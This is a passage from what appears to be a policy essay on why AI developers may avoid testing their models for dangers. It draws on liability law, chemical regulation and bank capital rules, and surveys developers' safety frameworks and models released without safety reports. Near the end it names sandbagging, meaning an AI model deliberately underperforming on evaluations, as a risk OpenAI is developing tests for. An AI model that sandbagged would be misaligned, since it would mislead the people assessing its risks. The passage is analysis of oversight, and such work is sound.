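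A scheme could also limit who sees the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options for evaluators who work inside a company, from publishing nothing to publishing detailed reports. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but then outsiders can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix the problems it finds. If a bad result went only to the regulator, it would still put the system in the high tier, but it wouldn't damage the developer's reputation. Because a bad result would then do the developer less harm, a smaller burden on untested systems would be enough to make testing worthwhile.

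### Liability for what a developer knows

A bad result can also cost a developer money in court. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that when a company investigates its product's risks, its records may help plaintiffs show that the product caused their injuries and that the company knew about the danger. Proof that the company knew can bring punitive damages on top of compensation.

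Suppose the developer expects to pay an extra K in damages after a bad result, because harm may happen even with the high tier's safeguards in place. Testing then pays only if u is greater than q(B + K) + t. If K is $5 million, the untested burden must exceed $5.5 million, so the provisional tier that cost $5 million no longer gives the developer a reason to test. If K is more than $20 million, even the precautionary default doesn't give it one.

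Test records can also help the defence. When OpenAI answered a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, it cited its mental health testing of the model, GPT-4o. Ramakrishnan grants that a diligent company can use its tests as proof of reasonable care, but thinks the tests give plaintiffs more to attack.

A developer's incentive to test depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was and whatever it knew. In the example, an untested system in the low tier would bring expected damages of $60 million. A developer liable for those damages would voluntarily adopt the high tier's safeguards, which cost $10 million. Not testing would therefore cost it $10 million even under deferral, so it would test. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) shows more generally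 that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about the risks they create, provided they are risk-neutral and uninsured.

The company must also be able to pay for the harm. If the small chemistry firm has assets of $3 million, it can't lose more than that, however many people its model harms. Even if a dangerous model were certain to cause a disaster, a 30% chance that the model is dangerous would give the firm an expected loss of $0.9 million, less than the price of the test.

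Insurance can also discourage testing. A developer that hasn't tested can buy cover at the average price for its kind of system, but one that tests may learn that its system is riskier and have to pay more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* that a risk-averse company may therefore turn down even free information. They also design a policy that avoids this problem, in which every company pays the same premium and one that discovers it is dangerous gets a rebate to cover the extra precautions.

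Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability only partly removes the incentive to avoid measuring risk, even for a solvent company. Juries can still award more against a company that knew about the danger, and evidence that the product caused the harm becomes even more damaging because the company can no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Economic models reach more optimistic conclusions partly because they rely on stronger assumptions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, for example, assume that courts work perfectly, but the victim of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which AI model the attacker used.

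The usual alternative to strict liability is negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The effect on testing depends on whether reasonable care includes finding out about the risk. Shavell analysed a "complete" negligence rule, under which failing to find out is itself negligent. If this rule added more than $4 million to the expected cost of not testing, the developer in the example would test even under deferral. But somebody would still have to prove that the product caused the harm. *Choosing Ignorance*, a law review article about toxic products, argues that manufacturers who do no research can generally avoid liability, because victims and government programmes are unlikely to do it for them.

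Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) applies to companies, courts may also treat a firm as knowing a fact if the firm was aware that the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The doctrine could cover a manager who suspects a dangerous side effect and orders staff not to run a check that is ready to go. It applies less easily to a developer that never set up the check, and that developer would more likely face a negligence claim.

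Several proposals aim to change these incentives. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and recommends that governments require documentation that courts and the public can examine. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, suggests safe harbours, which would protect a developer from some of the consequences of reporting a danger that has no remedy yet. In the example, a penalty for missing documentation raises u and a safe harbour lowers K, so each makes testing more attractive. But a safe harbour that forgave too much would give the developer less reason to fix what it found. Ramakrishnan wants a regulator, or independent experts with legal powers, to make sure that developers investigate, because no liability rule can do that reliably.

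### Choosing a default to get an answer

Contract law has a well-known rule that makes people share information. In the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill with a broken shaft stood idle while a carrier was late delivering the shaft to engineers, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

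The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used this case in 1989 to argue that a default rule need not be the one most parties would have chosen. In their view, lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to avoid the default. They called this a penalty default.

A precautionary default can work in the same way, and this changes the regulator's calculation. A system with a 3% chance of being dangerous falls below the 5% threshold, so a regulator who considers only the cost of mistakes would put it in the low tier and accept an expected $6 million of harm. Its developer would then have no reason to test. If the regulator puts it in the high tier instead, the developer buys the test and the system ends up in the right tier. The only cost, apart from any duties the system warrants, is the $1 million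 for the test. When a cheap and accurate test is available, the high tier is the better starting point for any system with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

This works only if the test exists. Without it, the high tier wastes an expected $9.7 million on the 3% system, and the regulator would do better to accept the $6 million of expected harm. A good test is therefore a reason for a stricter default, although people often argue for strictness on the grounds that nobody can measure the risk. Both arguments can hold where the possible harm is catastrophic.

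The miller already knew what a delay would cost him and only had to say so, but an AI developer has to pay to measure its system's risk and then convince a sceptical regulator. A penalty default therefore suits a developer with good tests and enough money much better than one with neither.

The default should also fall on whoever can most easily get the information. The chemistry firm knows its customers and its own retraining, but the original developer knows far more about the underlying model. If the scheme puts a burden only on the firm, the original developer's u is zero. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's technology. In this model, weak safety rules can backfire when they bind only the specialist, while stronger and better-placed rules can benefit everyone. Putting part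 of the default on the original developer would at least give it a reason to share its test results with the firm.

### When precaution fails to produce a test

Even a precautionary default gives a developer no reason to test if it is nearly certain of a bad result. If the developer in the example had a 95% chance of a bad result, testing would cost it an expected $10.5 million, while accepting the high tier would cost $10 million. The system probably belongs in the high tier anyway, but without testing, nobody finds out how it is dangerous or which safeguards it needs.

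The damage is greater when there is a tier above the high one. Suppose the top tier costs a developer $50 million, and a test has a 20% chance of putting the system there, a 10% chance of leaving it in the high tier and a 70% chance of clearing it. Testing would cost the developer an expected $12 million, so it prefers to leave the system untested in the high tier for $10 million. There is then a 20% chance that the system is under-classified, despite the precautionary default. Starting the system in the top tier would give the developer a reason to test again, but under most schemes that would be hard to justify for a system that is probably safe.

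### Tests that find little

The calculations so far have mostly assumed an accurate test. If the developer can choose the test, it will be tempted to choose one that misses dangers, because it avoids the high tier's duties when a danger is missed. The table shows the results for the original system, which has a 30% chance of being dangerous, if the regulator starts it in the high tier and accepts any clean result.

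| Test | Chance of a bad result | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm from a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $10 million | $0 |
| Catches every dangerous system | 30% | $4 million | $0 |
| Catches nine in ten | 27% | $3.7 million | $6 million |
| Catches two in ten | 6% | $1.6 million | $48 million |

The developer gains most from the worst test. At these figures, even the test that catches nine in ten brings society no net benefit. It saves an expected $7 million in wasted duties, but costs $1 million and allows an expected $6 million of harm.

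A competent regulator would reject a clean result from the weakest test, because the chance of danger would still be about 26%. But the regulator has to know how often the test misses danger, and it is usually the developer who can find out.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who can choose how to test what they sell. It predicts that simple pass-or-fail certificates will dominate such a market, and shows that a planner could improve it by raising the standard for certification. This suggests that an AI regulator should itself set the pass mark and ask for the full results, because a pass alone doesn't show whether a system passed easily or barely.

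The more a pass is worth to a developer, the stricter the test has to be. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) criticises ordinary statistical tests for ignoring what providers stand to gain, and argues that a good test should ideally keep providers that break the rules out of the market. If a developer knows its system is dangerous, the test that catches nine in ten dangerous systems gives it a 10% chance of avoiding $10 million of duties. That chance is worth $1 million, exactly what the developer would pay for the test. If the duties cost $100 million, the same chance would be worth $10 million, and the developer would certainly take the test. To deter it, the test would have to miss fewer than one dangerous system in a hundred. A test good enough for a minor product may therefore be too weak for a very profitable one, even if both are equally likely to be dangerous.

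Weak tests are even less reliable when developers can hide failed results, because a developer can repeat a test until the system passes. If each attempt costs $100,000 and a dangerous system has a 10% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, then 20 attempts cost $2 million and give an 88% chance of at least one clean result. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before they run it and to report every result. Under a precautionary default, the developer in the example would still have reason to run an honest first test, because it would expect to pay $4 million with the test and $10 million without it.

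## Evidence from chemical regulation and bank capital rules

A company has reason to test its product only if leaving it untested would cost more than the test plus the expected burden of a bad result. Chemical regulators and bank supervisors have applied rules that set those costs for decades, so the theory can be checked against their records. Most of the evidence fits, but chemical companies could also drop the product, an option the developer in the example lacked.

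### The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could gather information about industrial chemicals and restrict those that posed an unreasonable risk. When the EPA began its reviews in 1979, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and they all stayed on the market. To make a company test one of them, the EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that it was produced in large quantities and exposure was substantial. The EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary, so it needed considerable evidence about a chemical before it could require a company to produce more.

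The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. The EPA had reviewed about 2% of them internally and restricted five substances or groups of substances. An earlier GAO audit, *Toxic Substances* (1990), found that the EPA had complete test data for six chemicals 14 years after the Act passed. Procedure was part of the problem, because a rule requiring tests could take three to five years to finalise and companies then needed at least two more to carry it out (GAO, *Chemical Regulation*, 2013).

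Even the most common chemicals were poorly understood. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. Governments had agreed on six basic kinds of information for a first screening. The EPA found all six for about 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%.

A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started producing a new chemical and hand over any test data it had, but it didn't have to generate any. Most notices included no test data, and only about 15% included data on health or safety. The EPA filled the gap with computer models that compared each new chemical with tested ones of similar structure. The agency believed these models produced more false alarms than missed dangers, but their accuracy varied. In one industry study, they predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very well but were wrong about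 algae growth in roughly a quarter of cases.

The reviews did lead to some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005. In over 1,600 of those cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after the EPA had said it planned to require tests or restrict the chemical. EPA officials told GAO that companies often gave up when they were unsure of the market for a chemical and doubted they would recoup the cost of testing. When a company withdraws an untested chemical, nobody learns whether the public was protected from a harmful product or lost a safe and useful one.

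### Why a chemical company would rather not know

*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) argues that US environmental law rewards companies for not investigating their products. The EPA has to justify each restriction, so it generally leaves a chemical alone when nothing is known about it, and regulates or perhaps bans it when there is solid evidence of harm. A company that pays for research on its own product is therefore helping to produce evidence for restricting it.

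A duty to disclose can discourage testing. Under the Act, a company that learned that its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately, but it generally had no duty to report tests suggesting that the chemical was harmless.

Wagner adds that a clean study clears a chemical only of the harms it tested for, while a study that finds tumours in rats counts heavily against it, even if nobody is sure what the result means for humans. Customers also can't easily check or compare safety claims, so a company can't expect to earn back the cost of a clean study through higher sales.

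Companies also gain when a regulator has to prove more before it can act. In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's ban on asbestos, a known cause of lung cancer, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection. The EPA did not start another action under the same part of the Toxic Substances Control Act for at least six years.

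Untested chemicals already in use faced almost no regulatory burden. The theory predicts that companies won't test in that situation, and they mostly didn't. But this supports the theory less than it seems to, because toxicity tests could take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies might have skipped them to save money, even if they didn't fear the results.

Better evidence comes from cases in which the EPA gave companies more reason to test. The EPA formally decided not to require testing for about 250 chemicals. In a number of those cases, companies or other organisations had supplied the data while it was still writing a rule or negotiating an agreement, so a credible threat was apparently enough. Public pressure and cooperation also produced some information. Under a voluntary programme that began in 1998, companies started to provide basic data on about 2,800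 high-volume chemicals, though they would not cover about 300 of those on the original list. They could use existing studies and model predictions, so the programme is weaker evidence of their willingness to run new tests.

### No data, no market

The European Union shifted the burden of proof to companies with the REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. According to Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), a company may sell a chemical substance in the EU only if it has registered the substance and supplied the required safety information. The requirement applies from one tonne a year, and larger quantities require more information. Companies also had to register older substances, with deadlines between 2010 and 2018.

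Under REACH, regulators don't need to guess whether an unregistered substance is dangerous. A company that provides no data loses all its EU sales of the substance, which for a profitable product costs far more than the tests. The theory predicts that companies will submit a lot of data, and they did. Figures in *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* imply that companies submitted about 20,000 dossiers on substances above 100 tonnes a year for the first deadline alone. By the last deadline they had registered more than 20,000 different substances. Dossiers can use old studies, so these numbers don't count new tests, but they are far larger than the EPA's 200.

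Many of the dossiers broke the rules. By the end of 2013, the European Chemicals Agency had finished 1,130 checks, and 69% of the dossiers it evaluated did not comply. The agency had picked some at random and others because it had concerns, so the rate for all dossiers was probably lower. *REACH Compliance* (2020), published by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, describes a German project that examined more than 3,800 dossiers and assessed each type of information separately, such as toxicity to fish. On average, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and the reviewers could not reach a conclusion on the remaining 31%.

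The two failure rates are closer than they look, because one failed entry makes the whole dossier non-compliant. If every dossier had four entries, each with an independent 24% chance of failing, 67% of dossiers would contain at least one failure.

Companies could get away with poor data because the agency first checks only whether a dossier is complete, not whether its data are good. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of dossiers more closely. CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* reports that most companies fill a gap when the agency orders them to. So for most companies, the penalty for leaving out a test has been having to do it later, while sales continue.

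Suppose a proper test costs $1 million, and a company that skips it has a 5% chance of being caught and made to run it. The expected cost of skipping is $50,000. To remove the financial incentive to skip the test, the fine would have to be at least $19 million on top of the cost of the test. If the agency checked 30% of dossiers, a fine of about $2.3 million would be enough. The agency decided to widen its checks to about 30% of registered substances by 2027, after asking companies for more information in 211 of its 286 evaluations in 2018 (Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*).

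### An interim order in American law

Congress amended the US Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA now has to decide on the risk of every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order restricting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk, which in effect puts the chemical in a provisional tier. For older chemicals, if the EPA has sought more information and still can't tell whether a chemical is low priority, it must classify it as high priority. This default is only mildly precautionary, because a high-priority chemical gets a full evaluation rather than an immediate restriction.

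The original Act had already allowed interim orders, and by 2005 the EPA had used them for over 1,200 chemicals. Some orders required protection for workers until better data arrived. Others required toxicity tests once production passed a certain volume, so that a company paid for a test only when the chemical was selling well enough to cover it. A volume trigger suits harms that grow with the amount in use, but it would be much less suitable for the small firm's chemistry model, which could do its worst damage with a single customer.

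Like any provisional tier that doesn't expire, the orders under the old Act could leave a chemical's risk unknown indefinitely. The EPA could restrict a new chemical until it had enough data, but that section of the Act did not let it make the company produce the data. If an order required only gloves and good ventilation, a company could comply for decades for less than the price of a toxicity study. The 2016 law gave the EPA wider powers to demand tests, but the agency has to choose to use them.

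The main complaint since 2016 has been delay. The law gives the EPA 90 days for a review, and GAO found in 2023 that the agency had typically met that limit less than 10% of the time between 2017 and 2022. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group, counted 446 new chemicals under review early this year. Of these, 409 had passed the 90-day limit and 307 had waited at least a year. The waits are clearly long, although a list of pending cases exaggerates the typical delay because slow reviews stay on it longer.

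Under the 1976 Act, a company could generally start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days, but now it has to wait for the EPA to act. The EPA must work out the restrictions for each chemical before it can issue an order, so a rule meant to let companies sell under temporary safeguards can keep a chemical off the market for a year or more.

Sources disagree about who is to blame for the delays in the EPA's reviews of new chemicals. The Environmental Defense Fund, in *Industry is Scapegoating EPA for New Chemical Review Delays* (2023), pointed to incomplete submissions and long negotiations with companies over restrictions. The EPA cited a lack of staff and money. GAO concluded in *New Chemicals Program* (2025) that the agency lacked a systematic process for managing the work and assessing its performance. In *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, Borst (2025) described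 this finding as siding with the manufacturers. Manufacturing Dive reported that one manufacturer had told the auditors it did not know what to submit because the EPA's guidance dated from 1997.

Other critics think that the EPA is too lenient. In 2023 a group that represents public employees alleged that EPA managers were altering risk assessments to get chemicals approved, according to Chemical Processing. In August 2026 two environmental groups sued the agency for approving two new chemicals used to make semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). The same month, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ, 2026, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*). The EPA could be both too slow with safe chemicals and too lenient with harmful ones, so complaints from both sides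 don't show that it has struck the right balance.

### How far the chemical record applies to AI

A chemical doesn't change, so a good study of benzene from 1985 still applies, and a company can spread the cost of a study over the whole life of the product. A $1 million study costs about $33,000 a year if the chemical sells for 30 years, while a $1 million test of an AI model that its developer replaces after six months works out to $2 million a year. A "no data, no market" rule would therefore be much more expensive for leading AI developers, unless regulators let one test cover a line of similar models.

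Chemical regulators also have standard tests. The German reviewers could check each dossier for a particular kind of study done by a recognised method, yet they still failed to settle 31% of the entries. AI evaluators have no comparable list of accepted tests for dangerous capabilities, and some of their existing tests stop working within a year. An auditor would often have to argue about whether a test was any good before checking whether the developer had run it properly. A rule like REACH looks more promising for AI systems that do one narrow job, such as the software that reads retinal images.

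The experience with existing chemicals applies only partly to AI. Untested chemicals stayed in use for decades, whereas companies usually retire AI models within a few years. But people can keep using a downloadable model for as long as they have a copy, and the EU's exemption for AI systems already on sale gives companies a reason to leave those systems unchanged.

After the US EPA had reviewed a new chemical, the maker could expand production or sell it for other purposes without a new notice, unless the agency had written a specific rule. By 2005, it had done so for about 570 chemicals. This gap in review matters even more for AI, because a developer may only need to change its website to enter a new market, whereas a chemical maker may need new equipment.

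A similar backlog could also delay interim safeguards for AI. Many chemicals wait a year for a decision, and a leading developer could release six models in that time. A regulator that uses provisional tiers for AI would do better to publish standard interim safeguards in advance, so that they apply from the first day and officials negotiate only the exceptions.

### Better unrated than badly rated

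Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Basel II, the international standards that bank supervisors agreed in 2004, made the amount depend on risk. A bank using the standard method multiplied each loan by a risk weight and held capital of at least 8% of the result. The weight for a loan to a company depended on the company's credit rating.

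| Company's credit rating | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA- | 20% | 1.6 |
| A+ to A- | 50% | 4 |
| BBB+ to BB- | 100% | 8 |
| Below BB- | 150% | 12 |
| No rating | 100% | 8 |

A bank that lent 100 to a company rated below BB- needed 12 in capital, but only 8 if the same company had no rating. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits, the extra 4 costs it 0.4 a year. The bank could pass this on by charging the company 0.4 percentage points more interest.

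Getting rated lowered the capital charge on a bank's loans to a strong company and raised it on loans to a weak one. A company that expected either BB or B could not improve its bank's charge by getting rated, so it would have refused even a free rating if the charge were its only concern. A company with an equal chance of A and B faced an expected charge of 8, the same as without a rating. Before Basel II took effect, the trade publication The CFO concluded that a company likely to be rated B- or below might do best to avoid the rating agencies altogether.

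The supervisors had noticed part of the problem. Basel II let national authorities allow a bank to weight all its company loans at 100% regardless of ratings, but the bank had to do this consistently, so it couldn't use only the good ratings. Supervisors were also expected to raise the weight for unrated companies where the record of defaults justified it. The 100% weight had a reasonable purpose, since many sound companies are unrated simply because they are small and have never needed a rating. A 150% weight for all unrated companies would have made loans to these sound companies more expensive because a few others were hiding their risk.

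### Did borrowers respond?

Low ratings became a burden for companies. In *Risk-sensitive Basel regulations and firms' access to credit*, Gopalakrishnan, Jacob and Mohapatra studied companies in 52 countries. They found that after Basel II was introduced, companies rated B+ or lower borrowed less, by about 1.3% of their assets, and their cost of debt rose by 0.46 percentage points relative to better-rated companies. Hasan, Kim and colleagues found that banks raised their interest margins more after downgrades that increased the banks' capital requirements than after other downgrades. Upgrades brought no matching cut, even when they lowered the requirements.

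The best evidence that companies avoided ratings comes from India. In August 2016 the Reserve Bank of India raised the risk weight to 150% for companies that had lost or given up a rating and owed the banking system more than 1 billion rupees in total. From June 2017 it applied the same weight to every unrated company that owed more than 2 billion.

*Impact of Prudential Regulations for Unrated Exposures on the Rating Behaviour*, by Chavan and Ritadhi, measures the rule's effect by comparing companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it. A company owing 1.03 billion rupees is much like one owing 0.98 billion, but only the first faced the new rule. The paper also compares all large borrowers before and after the change. Among companies above the cut-off, the share that switched from rated to unrated fell from about 8% to 4%. The rule had little effect in its first quarter,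 but the effect appeared within a year and lasted at least two years. It was larger at state-owned banks, which generally had less capital to spare.

Both researchers worked at the Reserve Bank, which had made the rule, but the comparison is sound. It measures only how many companies gave up a rating, not how many never sought one. Still, the change is hard to explain unless some companies had been dropping ratings because of the capital charge. About a quarter of unrated companies with bad loans had previously held a rating and lost it before their banks reported the loan as bad.

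Smaller borrowers could still gain by having no rating. In the 2022 column *Non-cooperation movement of Indian borrowers*, Bandyopadhyay counted at least 21,000 companies that had stopped cooperating with rating agencies and had no usable rating from any of them. Most had been speculative grade, and some banks hinted to such customers that a rating was unnecessary. According to the column, both sides benefit because the bank saves capital and the borrower may get a lower interest rate. The *Commercial Banks Prudential Norms on Capital Adequacy Amendment Directions 2026* keep India's stricter weights for large borrowers.

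### Banks that measured the risk themselves

Basel II let large banks, with their supervisor's approval, estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own models instead of relying on credit ratings. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines how German banks used this option.

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for some years two large banks could lend to the same company while only one used its estimate to set capital for the loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimates used to set capital were 22% to 29% lower than the other banks' estimates. They were also lower than the actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans,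 an increase of 76%.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues found no sudden drop in the risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new method. The understatement was worst in loans that banks made after the change, so the incentive seems to have affected the models and new lending without banks having to alter old estimates.

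### What later rules changed

International supervisors revised the standards in 2017 but kept the gap for companies. An unrated company still generally has a risk weight of 100%, and one rated below BB- still has 150%. For loans to unrated banks, they replaced the single class with three grades. The lender now has to assign each bank to a grade using other evidence, and the worst grade has a weight of 150%.

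The revision also limits how much banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If the standard method called for 1,000 of capital, the bank's own models could reduce that to no less than 725. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by underestimating its risk, but it doesn't correct the estimates themselves.

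### How far the banking record applies to AI

The German result is the more worrying one for AI, because most developers run their own capability evaluations and decide what the results mean. The German banks understated risk even though supervisors had approved their models and everyone could eventually compare the estimates with defaults. Companies default every year, so poor estimates show up. There is no similar record of AI disasters to check a developer's estimates against, so a developer that understated risk would be harder to catch than a bank.

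Regulators could borrow the idea of a floor by letting a developer's own tests reduce its duties, but never below a minimum that depends on something easy to observe, such as training compute. That would limit how much a developer could gain from a weak test of a very large model. It would do little about the chemistry model, which used too little compute for such a floor to matter.

An AI regulator could also adapt India's rule for companies that lose a rating, by treating a developer that stops reporting a test as though it had failed that test. India's rule avoids penalising small firms that could never afford to be rated, and concentrates on borrowers whose missing rating is suspicious. However, AI developers often have a good reason to drop a test, because their models have reached the top of the scale, whereas a credit rating means much the same from one year to the next. The regulator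 would therefore have to let developers replace such a test with a harder one, and someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the new test was really harder.

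## What AI developers measure and what they leave unmeasured

If AI developers respond to incentives as chemical companies and Indian borrowers did, they should test most where they lose something by leaving a danger unmeasured, and least where they lose nothing. The public record fits this fairly well, with some clear exceptions. But nearly all of that record concerns what developers promise and publish, and a developer can run a test without disclosing the result.

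### Promises to look for new dangers

A developer's own safety framework largely determines the consequences of leaving a danger unmeasured, because it sets out which dangers have thresholds and safeguards. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, for a practice it doesn't mention, to 100%, and gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important. One researcher scored governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

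Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the industry's youth only partly explains the low scores.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and none scored more than 10%. Amazon and G42 came closest, hinting that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks".

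The theory predicts this. A danger outside a framework's categories has no threshold, so a company has to decide what to do about such a danger only if it finds one. A more innocent explanation is that it's hard to promise to search for something you can't yet describe. But OpenAI once made such a promise in an early version of its framework, which set up a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and called its existing list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Researchers have also published methods for open-ended searches, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation.

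Meta is a partial exception. It plans regular workshops on new threats and promises to design tests for any it finds. However, new risks enter its framework only once a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, which could be late.

These scores measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A small company that isn't building dangerous models can also easily promise a lot. G42 came third, and SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write G42's framework.

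### Grades for conduct

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

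The Future of Life Institute gave no company higher than a C+ for risk assessment, and it gave four of the nine an F. OpenAI did best because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers. The reviewers found that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research, and no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. Under such a framework, neither a bad result nor a missing one has consequences for the developer.

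The experts chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions rather than measurements. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. Both the index and the SaferAI study find that even the leaders leave a lot undone, but they differ on whether Meta or Google DeepMind does better.

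### Models released without a safety report

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card or model card describing the tests they ran. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google said the release was experimental, although it had also promoted the model as its most capable yet. It published a card in April.

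In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better at programming than some existing models, and did not publish a system card. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

Both explanations rely on a label that the developer chooses. If a promise to publish tests covers only finished frontier models, a developer can exempt a model by calling it experimental or ordinary, much as rewriting a website can take a system off the EU's high-risk list. The label may be accurate, but outsiders would need the missing report to check.

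In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The company said it had evaluated the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August.

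*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a colleague, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 covered only the ordinary version, not the more expensive Pro version. The same was true of GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released in March 2026 and which led several benchmarks. Mahajan and the colleague discovered the gap after they ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake and it did noticeably better than the version they had meant to test.

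Mahajan and a colleague first presented GPT-5.4 Pro as a new model that OpenAI had released untested, then corrected themselves. Pro is probably the ordinary model with extra computation, which lets it work through a problem several times and choose the best answer. If so, OpenAI could argue that its tests of the underlying model were enough. But OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that such extra computation can raise scores, and it tested GPT-5's Pro version on biology because the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. Mahajan and the colleague think it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro poses a catastrophic risk, but they object that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the extra computation had brought it closer to a threshold.

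Missing reports are far more common in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested many more models privately. The count also doesn't show how many of the 857 were minor variants, for which a separate report would have added little.

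Published reports can also have gaps. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, which can inflate test scores. It also found similar steps backwards in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

### Risks that OpenAI stopped tracking

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigns and investigating influence operations. Those measures may work well, but none of them has a capability threshold, so a test that found a new model unusually persuasive would no longer trigger a fixed set of safeguards.

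The same update set five conditions that a danger must meet before OpenAI tracks it, including that it be measurable. This condition is reasonable for a framework built on measurement, but it means that OpenAI in effect defers classifying any danger that nobody can measure, and that developing a good test for such a danger can bring the company new duties. OpenAI listed five areas that did not yet meet its conditions, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and the ability to work independently for long periods, and said it was developing evaluations for them.

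One of these areas, long-range autonomy, soon became the subject of a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project complained about the model's missing safeguards, and OpenAI replied that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no definitive test for that ability and relied on proxies.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific legal obligations. The document brings back some of the missing dangers, covering harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in all four categories. By mid-September it had released GPT-5.6 and Astra without publishing a tier for either model in any category.

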